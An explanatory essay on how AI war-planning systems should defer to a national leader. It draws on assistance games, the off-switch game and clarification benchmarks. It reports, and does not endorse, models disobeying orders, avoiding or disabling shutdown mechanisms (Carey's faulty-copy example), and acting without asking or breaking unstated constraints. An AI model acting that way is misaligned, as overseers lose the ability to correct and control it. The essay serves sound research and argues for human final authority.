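They describe this with a model borrowed from signal processing, which sorts the system's activity by how quickly it changes. A(*f*) is the activity at each frequency *f*. Low frequencies hold what changes slowly, which for them includes the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives. High frequencies hold quick reactions to local events. Like an equalizer, a weighting function W(*f*) strengthens some frequency bands and damps others according to priorities, acceptable risk and conditions. Applying W to A gives S(*f*), the system's actual behaviour. For a warship in the strait, the order to stay away from the neighbour's coast would be low-frequency and heavily weighted, while sudden turns to avoid small boats would be high-frequency and left free or damped depending on the risk. They are also adapting fuzzy logic, which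 allows values between true and false, so that control can shift by degrees between person and machine.

The proposal is an opinion piece in Breaking Defense and reports no trials. Its mathematics is still closer to an analogy than a design. S(*f*) means the system's behaviour in the text but "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption, and the piece does not explain how to turn a sentence of intent into a frequency or a weight.

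The idea is sensible for fast decisions, though. A ship defending itself against a missile has seconds, so its captain must decide beforehand what it may shoot at. Some limits, such as the laws of war, do change slowly. Annett and Giordano are also right that a veto at the end comes too late. But that supports consulting people earlier as much as it supports not consulting them. Asking the ministry about the purpose of the fifty-mile limit before planning starts would not delay a strike.

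The assumption that intent changes slowly is a problem. Kennedy's strike plans for Cuba changed within a day, and he later held back the agreed reprisal for the downing of a U-2. SYNTHComm would encode that kind of advance decision in its weights, so it would have sent the aircraft unless somebody had remembered to update the weights. The model also shifts influence from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic, which is when a leader is especially likely to change her mind.

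Annett and Giordano could answer that people can reset the weights, and that their model allows for settings that respond to context. Resetting the weights works if the leader knows she has changed her mind, tells someone, and that person knows which weights to alter. She must also have already worked out the trade-offs, such as how many weeks of delay she would accept to make war with the neighbour a little less likely. Weights don't include the reasons for them, so an engineer who finds a high number beside "neighbour's border" can't tell whether a new treaty has made it unnecessary.

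Mission command has a version of the same weakness. Moltke's officers could depart from the plan because its purpose stayed fixed, and neither he nor the American manual gives a subordinate much guidance on what to do if the purpose changes. People cope partly by noticing information that wasn't addressed to them. A captain who hears on the radio that his government has opened talks with the coastal state will probably telephone before he attacks the cliffs, though his orders haven't changed. Software can follow the news as well as he can, but to act as he does, it would also have to account for the possibility that its commander's intent has changed, and SYNTHComm has no term for that uncertainty.

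## What does it mean for a machine to be uncertain about its objective?

In an assistance game, a machine must learn a person's goal while helping with it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out the standard version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They built on inverse reinforcement learning, in which software watches somebody act and infers what goal would explain the actions. The machine shouldn't simply adopt that goal as its own. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. So they gave the machine one permanent objective, to do as well as possible by the person's own standard, and left it to find out what that standard is.

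### The parts of the game

For the closed strait, an assistance game would have these parts:

- A set of states, *S*, lists the situations the world can be in, such as which lanes are mined, where the ships are and whether the coastal state is still talking.
- Two sets of actions list what the leader and the planner can do. She can sign a directive, answer a question or veto a plan. The planner can draft a plan, ask a question or submit a plan for approval.
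- A transition rule, *T*, gives the probability of each next state after any pair of actions.
- A set of possible aims, Θ, contains everything she might want from the war. Her true aim, *θ*, is one of them, and only she can see it.
- A reward function, *R*, scores each state and pair of actions for a given *θ*. Both players receive the same score.
- A prior, *P*₀, gives the probability of each starting state and each aim before anybody has acted. Both players know it.
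- A discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later results count compared with earlier ones.

The players try to maximize the same expected total score, so the planner can't shirk in Feaver's sense. Economists assume that an employee has desires of his own, but in this game the only source of trouble is that the machine doesn't know *θ*. This assumes that engineers have built the machine to pursue only the shared score, which may not be true of a real system.

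The planner learns by Bayes' rule. When the leader does something, the planner multiplies the old probability of each aim by the probability that she would have done this if she had that aim, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting to force the coastal state to withdraw its missiles from the cliffs, and 0.4 to her mainly wanting to keep peace talks alive. She then orders her ambassador to stay in the coastal state's capital. Say the probability that she would do this is 0.3 if she wanted a withdrawal and 0.9 if she wanted the talks to survive. The products are 0.18 and 0.36, which rescale to one third and two thirds. After one order that doesn't mention the missiles, the planner should treat the talks as twice as likely as the withdrawal to be her main concern.

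Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in the best joint play the machine needs to track only the current state and the probabilities it currently assigns to its possible objectives. The game therefore reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which one decision-maker acts without seeing everything that matters. POMDPs are very hard to solve, but general games between two players with private information are much harder.

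They also found that the person should sometimes act differently because the machine is watching. In their example, a woman and a robot make staples and paperclips. She makes two items first, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she values staples very slightly more than paperclips and thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, and the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them. She does better by making one of each. She loses a little on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each.

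A leader's orders can teach the planner in the same way. She might hold her minesweepers back from the neighbour's coast on a day when the risk is trivial, losing a day's work, to show the planner how much she cares about the neighbour. But this helps only if the planner treats her orders as partly meant to teach it. Software that assumes she always picks the militarily best option would conclude that the lane near the border didn't matter to her.

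### Why a planner would submit its plan

A planner that is uncertain about the aim has a reason to let the leader stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved this in *The Off-Switch Game* for a robot that a person may want to switch off. The robot has one action available and is uncertain of its value to her, *U*. It can act at once, which may involve disabling the switch. It can shut itself down, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling her what it intends, waiting, and accepting her decision to approve the action or press the switch.

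The proof is short. If the robot decides alone, it can either act, which is worth the average of *U* over everything it thinks possible, or stop, which is worth 0. It will choose whichever is larger. If it defers to somebody who knows *U* and judges correctly, she approves the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The robot then gets the better of *U* and 0 in every case, and this can't average less than choosing one option for all cases. Written out, the gain from deferring is

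Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) ≥ 0,

where E means the average over the robot's probabilities. The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action's being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the planner proposes a strike on the cliff batteries. The strike would be worth +50 if the leader wants to force a withdrawal, because it would speed one up, and −60 if she wants to keep the talks going, because it would end them. These values are invented, and the probabilities of the two aims are still the planner's original 0.6 and 0.4.

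| What the planner does | She wants a withdrawal (0.6) | She wants the talks to survive (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the strike | +50 | −60 | 6 |
| Drops the strike | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Submits it to a leader who judges correctly | +50 | 0 | 30 |

If the planner acts alone, it should strike, since 6 is more than 0. Submitting the strike for her approval raises the average to 30. The gain of 24 comes entirely from the cases in which she would say no, because a 0.4 chance of losing 60 is an average loss of 24.

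If the order to the ambassador had come first, the planner would put the probability that the strike is wanted at one third. The strike would then be worth about −23 on average, so a planner deciding alone should drop it. Submitting it would still be worth almost 17, because she might want it and can reject it if she doesn't. A planner with this objective has a reason to bring her plans it expects her to reject, as long as it isn't sure she will.

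An advisory planner can't launch a strike, so for most of today's systems "acting" means giving the staff one plan as the answer, and "deferring" means telling the leader that the plan depends on which aim she has. The same calculation applies, though the staff may catch some of the errors.

If the planner is certain that she wants a withdrawal, striking is worth 50 and submitting the strike can't be worth more. If she might veto it by mistake, submitting is worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a machine that is certain about *U* has no reason to defer except to a person who never errs. A planner with a fixed objective is certain in this way. It might still submit its plans because a regulation or a separate program forced it to, but its objective would give it no reason to.

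The result depends on several conditions besides the leader's good judgment. Answering must not burden her, and the strike must be worth as much after her answer as before. Her verdict must also be the machine's only source of information about *U*. If the machine could learn from somewhere else, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide. This condition is unlikely to hold for a real planner, which could also learn from the leader's cables and speeches. The machine's probabilities must be sound, and the leader must choose based on what the action is worth to her. If the machine models her veto as a random event, like lightning hitting the power supply, it gains nothing from leaving itself open to that veto.

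### Leaders who misjudge

Leaders do not always know whether a strike serves their aims. On the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy said the United States would certainly hit the missile sites, and he might have approved a plan to do it.

Suppose the leader gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, whichever aim she has. Submitting the strike is then worth an average of 0.6 × 50 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 60 × *e* = 30 − 54*e*. This is more than the 6 from acting alone as long as *e* is below about 0.44. If she errs one time in four, submitting averages 16.5, so the planner should still ask her. If she decides by tossing a coin, submitting averages 3, and the planner does better acting alone.

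As the planner becomes surer of the leader's aim, the error rate it should tolerate in her verdicts falls quickly. At 95 percent confidence that she wants a withdrawal, striking without asking averages 44.5, and submitting the strike to a leader who never errs averages 47.5. The planner should then submit the strike only if she errs less than about 6 percent of the time. Overconfidence therefore produces bad plans and also makes the leader's veto look like a source of error to avoid.

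Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a more realistic leader, whose mistakes are commoner when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from deferring is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ is how steeply her chance of approving the action rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first part of the formula is large when the machine is very unsure and she can tell good actions from bad ones. The second is large when the machine has strong grounds for its guess and she often overrules it. In the paper's example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

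A designer could protect the veto by making the machine less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, such a machine deferred more but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. For example, a planner that has no idea what the leader wants can't choose which of fifty plans to bring her.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modeled a person who gives a robot an order at each step, which the robot may follow or ignore in favor of another action. Both aim to satisfy her preferences, but her orders don't always serve them. They proved that the best robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by inferring her preferences from her orders and acting on those preferences. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders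 that were best for her.

They didn't recommend disobedient robots for now, because the result changes when the robot's model of her is wrong. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and can perform worse than one that follows every order. In the strait, the missing feature could be the leader's fear of the neighbouring power. A planner without that feature would attribute her repeated rejections of the most efficient flight paths to poor judgment.

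Milli and colleagues suggest building the robot to err towards obedience. Irrelevant extra features in its model of a person's preferences make it more obedient, so designers should include too many possible concerns rather than too few. The researchers also recommend that the robot estimate the preferences of the person giving orders as whatever best explains her orders, without weighing them against a prior. Such a robot will follow her first order if any preferences could explain it. Finally, the robot can obey for a trial period while checking how well its model would have predicted her orders, and go on obeying if the model does badly. A trial period of ten orders worked well in their simulations of made-up people with ten preferences and ten possible actions, but a leader may not make ten comparable decisions in a whole war.

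Another objection would remain even if the machine's estimates were better. Huntington and Cohen disagreed about much else, but both gave the civilian the final say even when she is wrong. In the off-switch game, the machine defers to her only as long as her judgment improves the result. A general who thinks his president errs half the time still may not bomb the cliffs without her approval, however good his estimates are. An AI planner should be under the same rule, so its deference can't depend only on calculating whether her judgment helps.

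### A planner with the wrong list of aims

Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the aims on the planner's list. If keeping the talks alive is not on the list, its probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it because the rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The leader could keep her ambassador in place, cancel sorties and praise the negotiators, and the planner would still attribute each action to some other aim.

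Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses a small example to show how a programmer's mistake can undermine the off-switch result. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one copy in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system counts the −50 as +54 and takes the risky option whatever the person says. This does real harm 5 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in all the other cases together.

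Giving her a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty copy treats her order to stop as information about her wishes, but its reward function favors carrying on whatever wishes it infers. It is uncertain about what she wants, as the theory recommends, and it still disobeys her. The earlier proofs don't cover this case because they hold only when the machine's probabilities and reward function are correct.

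Carey then makes the system obey the shutdown order whatever it calculates. She can now get 1 from a sound copy and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But the faulty copy will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can, and the losses then return. Rewarding the system for shutting down fails too, since a sound copy would then shut down to get the reward. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors and that the system has no incentive to remove.

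This means that uncertainty about the aim shouldn't be a planner's only safeguard. It doesn't refute assistance games, and Carey thinks a system with such a module could fit within them. Davidovic's controls outside the language model would give the same kind of protection and would also enforce the rule that the leader decides even when she is wrong.

The planner's model of the leader can be wrong, as can its list of her possible aims. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that nobody can learn anything about a person's goals from her behaviour without assuming something about how she errs. Suppose the leader approves the strike. She may want to force a withdrawal and judge correctly that a strike will help. Or she may want the talks to survive and believe, wrongly, that a strike will bring the coastal state back to the table. Her approval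 fits both explanations equally well, and the planner can tell them apart only by assuming something about her judgment. Asking for her reasons would help, though she could be mistaken about those too.

A planner with a complete list of possible aims can also be impossible to correct if it starts with the wrong beliefs about them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from toy blocks. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second can take it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person places blocks as if she were alone. If she wants the first shape but the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the second, she can't stop it from building the second. A block on top would strengthen the robot's mistaken belief, and a block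 at the side is too weak as evidence to correct it, because people building the second shape would put one there half the time.

The robot can avoid this mistake by assuming that the person knows it is watching. If she wanted the shape that allows either move, she would put her block on top, because that move fits no other shape. A block at the side must therefore mean she wants the other shape, and the robot corrects itself in one step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this method gives the best possible play in a special class of games, but they say the general problem is intractable.

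An order that fits every possible aim gives war-planning software little information about which aim the leader has. If she sends more ships to the strait, she may be preparing to escort tankers or to bomb the cliffs. Software that treats her order as support for whichever aim it already rated most likely will grow steadily more confident without learning anything about her aim.

### What each side doesn't know

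In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, but a national leader doesn't know everything relevant that her AI planner knows. The planner may have processed thousands of intelligence reports that she will never see, and she may know about a secret offer that nobody has told the planner. Most of Kennedy's advisers didn't know that his brother had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey.

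In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that a machine that serves its user perfectly should then sometimes act without asking. In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to work only on the old system or only on the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, for a payoff of −1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5.

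If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing whether the code is old or new. Her best policy is to refuse if she has the old system and agree if she has the new one, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, partly because she can then infer from being asked that the code is new.

Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving her more information makes the machine defer to her less. The same can happen if the machine knows less, or if it can send her a few more messages. They also proved that the machine can always defer without loss if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. A machine that can tell her everything it has observed meets the first condition. In the file example, an assistant that could tell her which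 code it had would always ask, and the average would rise to 2.

That is a good argument for planners that explain their evidence along with their proposals. But a leader with an hour to spare can't take in everything a planner has read, and the guarantee fails when the planner can give her only a summary. If she insists that the planner always ask, she may sometimes get a worse result than if it had acted alone.

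She should accept that loss for strikes. In the example, the assistant risks a mistake with a penalty of 1 if it doesn't ask. Mistakes in a war can be far worse, and the planner may misjudge how much worse. Garber and colleagues also assume that an action is worth the same whether or not she has approved it. This doesn't hold for strikes, because a leader who is negotiating must be able to promise other governments that her forces will not do certain things.

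### How far the method scales

Until recently, these results mostly concerned toy problems. Solving an assistance game means planning over every belief the machine might come to hold, and the computation grows explosively. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows the goal, and it dropped the assumption that the person is rational. Even so, researchers usually worked with about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where a robot helped somebody collect lemons or gemstones.

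Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested an assistant in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant tries to help a person build a house that it can't see in advance. They first tried a popular form of reinforcement learning, which improves software by trial and error. It failed because early guesses about where to put a block were usually wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict what the person will do next and what will earn reward. A separate search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to plan.

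In tests, a simulated builder working alone finished about 71 percent of a house with 200 block placements and removals. With AssistanceZero's help, about 80 percent was finished, and the builder needed only 158. AssistanceZero did 27 percent of the construction, compared with 7 percent for the best assistant trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

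A leader would want that last behaviour from a planner, which should work out from one veto what else she would object to. But Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant could learn what people tend to build from a collection of houses, and every block was simply right or wrong. Nobody has a comparable collection of war aims, and sorties aren't scored that way. The players also knew exactly which house they wanted, whereas leaders may not know exactly what they want from a war.

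*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with proven guarantees for a person and an assistant who learn to understand each other through repeated play. Over many rounds, the pair earn at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best joint strategy would have earned, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The goal may change between rounds, but only if the sequence is fixed beforehand, regardless of what the assistant does. The assistant must also see the reward after each round. These conditions are reasonable for an assistant that somebody uses every day, but a government fights few wars, and it may be years before anyone can say what a campaign was worth.

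None of these methods can work directly with a goal stated in ordinary language, such as "reopen the strait without drawing in the neighbour". Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, address this by using a language model within an assistance game. Their system, REVOIR, has the model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation so far. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

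On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. But the users were also language models, and REVOIR relies on the model's own list of interpretations. If that list omits the talks, REVOIR gives them no weight when deciding whether to ask, and later answers won't necessarily add them.

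REVOIR doesn't require retraining, so a defence contractor could probably try it on a planner now. Developers build ordinary language models differently, training them first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rating single answers discourages a model from asking what the user meant, because a confident reply tends to score better than a question. They propose training language models through assistance games instead, but leave this to future work.

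The behaviour of current models fits their argument. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measures how much models reduce their uncertainty about a user's task before they commit to an interpretation. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family exchanged only one to three turns with the user and hardly reduced their uncertainty on any of the three tests. The Qwen3.5 models took six to eight turns and reduced it considerably more. Greater size did not prevent overconfidence. On a test of computer-terminal tasks, the largest Qwen3.5 model was confidently right more often than the smallest, but it was also confidently wrong 17.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for the smallest.

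Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning-effort settings. A headquarters that used a higher setting for its AI planner to work on a vague directive might therefore get a longer plan and fewer questions about what the directive meant.

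## When should a planner stop and ask, and when should it act?

A planner that is unsure of its leader's aim does better, on average, to submit a strike for her approval than to launch it on its own judgment, provided that asking has no drawbacks. In a war, the coastal state may move its missiles while the planner waits for a reply, and the leader has to put something else aside to give one. The planner therefore has to weigh the value of her answer against the delay and the interruption.

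### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, took the idea from a 1961 book on decision theory by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and applied it to language-model agents. Their agent works in four steps:

1. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and finds the action with the highest average value. This is the value of acting now.
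2. For each question it could ask, it imagines the possible answers. It updates its probabilities for each answer and finds the best action again.
3. It averages the values of those best actions, giving more weight to likelier answers. The amount by which this average exceeds the value of acting now is the value of the question.
4. It subtracts the cost of asking. If the best question is still worth something, the agent asks it. Otherwise it acts.

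In symbols, the agent should ask when

E[*V*(*b*′)] − *c* > *V*(*b*),

where *b* is its present set of probabilities, *b*′ is the set it would have after an answer, *V* is the value of the best action under those probabilities, and *c* is the cost of asking. For a war planner, *c* covers both the delay and the leader's attention. *V*(*b*) should include the value of any chance to correct the action afterwards.

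In the example of the strike on the cliff batteries, acting at once was worth 6 on average, and submitting the strike to a leader who judges correctly was worth 30. The planner should ask her if the delay and the interruption together would reduce that value by less than 24.

Suppose the strike comes in waves, and the leader can halt it after the first wave if it is a mistake. A wrong strike then loses 10 instead of 60. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26, so asking first is better only if the loss from asking is less than 4. This assumes that somebody notices the mistake in time. If the probability of that is *h*, acting at once is worth 6 + 20*h*, and asking first is better only if the loss from asking is less than 24 − 20*h*.

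Asking is also less valuable when she could tolerate one plan under either aim. Suppose escorting tankers would be worth 20 if she wants a withdrawal and 30 if she wants the talks to survive. A planner that can't ask should choose the escorts, which average 24. If it had her answer, it could choose the strike or the escorts to suit her aim and average 42.

| Situation | Acting now | Acting after her answer | Ask if it costs less than |
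|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop a wrong strike | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| An even chance of stopping it early | 16 | 30 | 14 |
| Somebody will certainly stop it early | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| Nobody can stop it, but escorts are available | 24 | 42 | 18 |

Delay often does less harm than it seems to. If waiting lets the coastal state hide some launchers, the strike loses value, but that matters only if the leader wanted the strike. Its value to her could fall from 50 to 10 before asking became as bad as striking blindly, because asking would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

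A question can be worthless even when the planner is very uncertain. If it asks the leader whether she wants the strait reopened, she will say yes under either aim, and the planner will learn nothing. It may not know whether she would accept a toll, but if the same escort plan suits both cases, her answer won't change what it does this week. Asking whenever confidence falls below some threshold ignores whether the answer would be useful and how much is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, where a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10, and on choosing flights and shopping online. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned rival in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking.

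### REVOIR

Dong and colleagues' agent treats its action as final. REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based on assistance games, also allows for a user who can object afterwards. A user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* without saying whether she means the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. REVOIR considers five possible meanings and five possible questions. It drafts an answer before asking anything and another after each imagined reply. It penalizes questions and replies only when they exceed word limits that the user sets. If she can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the value of a second attempt to the value of answering at once.

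One of its two test domains was a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions like the one about Santa. With a small language model and the most generous word limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct that answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. The rival methods generally didn't ask fewer questions when they could be corrected. A version of REVOIR that asked questions to reduce its uncertainty, whether or not the answer would improve, asked as many as nine and scored slightly lower. The differences in quality were small throughout. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.49 when it answered without asking and 0.62 when it had seen the correct answer, so REVOIR's advantage here was mostly that it bothered the user less.

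The other domain was a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects, where the assistant had to make breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences with about two questions per person, while the model trained to ask questions asked nearly ten and satisfied 44 percent. An assistant that always asked put 22 questions to the user and satisfied only 51 to 52 percent, but it also planned differently, so the extra questions may not explain its lower score.

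REVOIR needed example profiles of other users to do this well. Without them, it satisfied 50 to 52 percent. It also did much better when it tracked each preference separately. When it had no examples and guessed a person's whole profile at once, it satisfied only 33 to 36 percent, about the same as an ordinary language model. A war planner would probably also do better with separate probabilities for whether the leader would accept a toll, how much she fears the neighbouring power and whether she wants the coastal government gone than with a short list of complete war aims.

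Nine people read some of the conversations about ambiguous questions to check the language models that played the users. They agreed with the simulated user's verdict in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where the simulated user had rejected an answer. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and in the kitchen it had to ask everything before it started cooking, whereas a war planner would also have to ask during the campaign. But REVOIR held up when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user inattentive, so that one reply in five was something like "just go with your best guess", which busy leaders also say.

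Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4 mini asked almost no questions at reasoning settings above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think reasoning models ask less at higher settings because they spend most of the extra effort composing a better answer and little of it checking whether they have understood the request.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from four versions. Such answers outscored every method that asked questions, including REVOIR, though the scoring didn't penalize length. The equivalent for a leader would be one plan for each aim she might have, as in General Dempsey's letter on Syria. This is often better than a question when there are two or three possible aims, but with twenty she would have to do the planner's job of sorting through them.

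### How often AI agents ask

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor, measured how often five leading models ask questions when their instructions are incomplete. The researchers took tasks that the models could usually do, removed important information, and let the models question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 did so in 81 to 97 percent of trials, depending on the kind of task, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0 to 50 percent. On one set of tasks, asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47 to 78 percent, compared with 100 percent when it had full instructions. But GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked anything. The most common fault in all the models was packing several questions into one.

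Newer models also vary in how often they ask for clarification, and the software around them matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, the programs that feed a model its information and carry out its actions. Over 20,160 runs, it compared complete instructions with versions in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of the incomplete cases with one harness, and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. A defence ministry that buys a planner should therefore test the whole product, because a model that asks sensible questions in one contractor's software may not ask them in another's.

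The agents coped worst with missing constraints. When Huang and colleagues left out a restriction, the agents completed 77.5 percent of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the restriction every time. This is partly due to the test's design, since agents can't deliberately follow a rule they haven't been told about, but they also rarely asked whether there was one. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent where the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent where a constraint was. A planner that behaved like this might ask what the leader wanted if her directive named no goal. But if the directive didn't mention a neighbour's border, the planner would probably route flights across it without asking.

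Higher stakes also do not seem to make agents much more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of coding agents on 69 families of tasks modelled on real computing incidents. Unclear instructions about which system to change led agents to change the wrong one, and cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier work in which ten models asked too few questions, a problem that grew as conversations got longer, and in which agents invented missing details instead of asking.

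*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) blames training, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, and warns that models tend to fall back on safe, generic questions that tell them little. But developers can train models to ask. In one test, an agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases, including those with complete instructions.

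All of these tests use routine tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, for which the researchers know the correct result. They can't show how well an agent would question a prime minister about a war, where nobody knows the correct answer. But an agent that fails to ask about details as simple as which folder to open is unlikely to ask about the purpose of a blockade.

### Which decisions are worth a question

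The rule gives different verdicts depending on whether the choice turns on the leader's aim, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it can wait. For the closed strait, some typical decisions sort themselves like this:

| Decision | Turns on her aim? | Can anyone undo it? | Can it wait? | What the planner should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally safe lanes to sweep first | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Choose one |
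| Whether to draft an escort plan or a campaign against the cliffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Draft both, then ask |
| Moving bombers to a base near the neighbouring power | Yes | Only in part | Usually | Ask |
| The first strike on the cliff batteries | Yes | No | Usually | Ask |
| Shooting down a missile on its way to a ship | Hardly | No | No | Act under rules set beforehand |
| Hitting a launcher beside the neighbour's border that is about to fire | Yes | No | No | Follow an answer obtained beforehand |

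An advisory planner mostly writes drafts, which anyone can discard, so it should usually draft first and bring its questions to the leader along with the drafts. It should ask a question before drafting if the answer would determine which drafts are worth the staff's time, such as what the fifty-mile limit is for.

Whether a decision is reversible depends partly on politics. An air force that moves bombers forward can fly them home a few days later, but by then a neighbouring country may have mobilized, and its government may not believe the explanation. Inaction can be irreversible too. If the staff releases the transport ships because nobody has mentioned a landing, the leader may lose that option until spring without ever having rejected it. A planner should treat letting an option expire as a decision, and ask the leader before the deadline.

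A planner should ask some questions without calculating whether they justify a delay. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that nearly everyone wants a person to decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China said jointly in 2024 that AI systems should not have the authority to launch them. The rule gives the same result, since a mistaken launch would do far more harm than almost any delay. But a planner must get any approval that the law or the leader requires, including for the first strike on the cliffs, even when the rule favors acting without it. The rule is for deciding what else to ask her.

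Keating also warns that having a person present doesn't remove the risks of these systems. He suggests that people picture Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and decided not to pass it on. Petrov was useful because he doubted the machine, and a leader who approves whatever the planner submits adds very little.

### Too many questions

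A planner that overestimates the benefit of each answer, or underestimates the burden of asking, will ask the leader too many questions, and her replies will get worse. If a long day of questions raises her error rate from zero to one in four, the value of asking her about the strike falls from 24 to 10.5. According to the military historian James Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, the Israeli targeting system Lavender reportedly found targets so fast early in the Gaza war that commanders had 20 seconds to decide on each. A decision made in 20 seconds is probably not much better than the machine's own guess.

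Pu and colleagues told an agent how busy its user was. When they said the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 trials. When they said the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. Each question then raised the agent's score more on average, but the total gain over not asking was only 17 points, compared with 26 for the patient user. The agent had cut some useful questions along with the trivial ones.

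In a real headquarters, many planners would compete for the same leader's time. Suppose she can answer three questions a day, and thirty planners each have one that seems worth slightly more than the few minutes it would take her. Each planner is right to ask by its own calculation, but together they ask ten times as many questions as she can answer. A question is then worth asking only if it is more valuable than the one it displaces, which no single planner can judge. Somebody, perhaps a small staff with its own software, has to collect the questions, merge those that overlap and send her the three most valuable.

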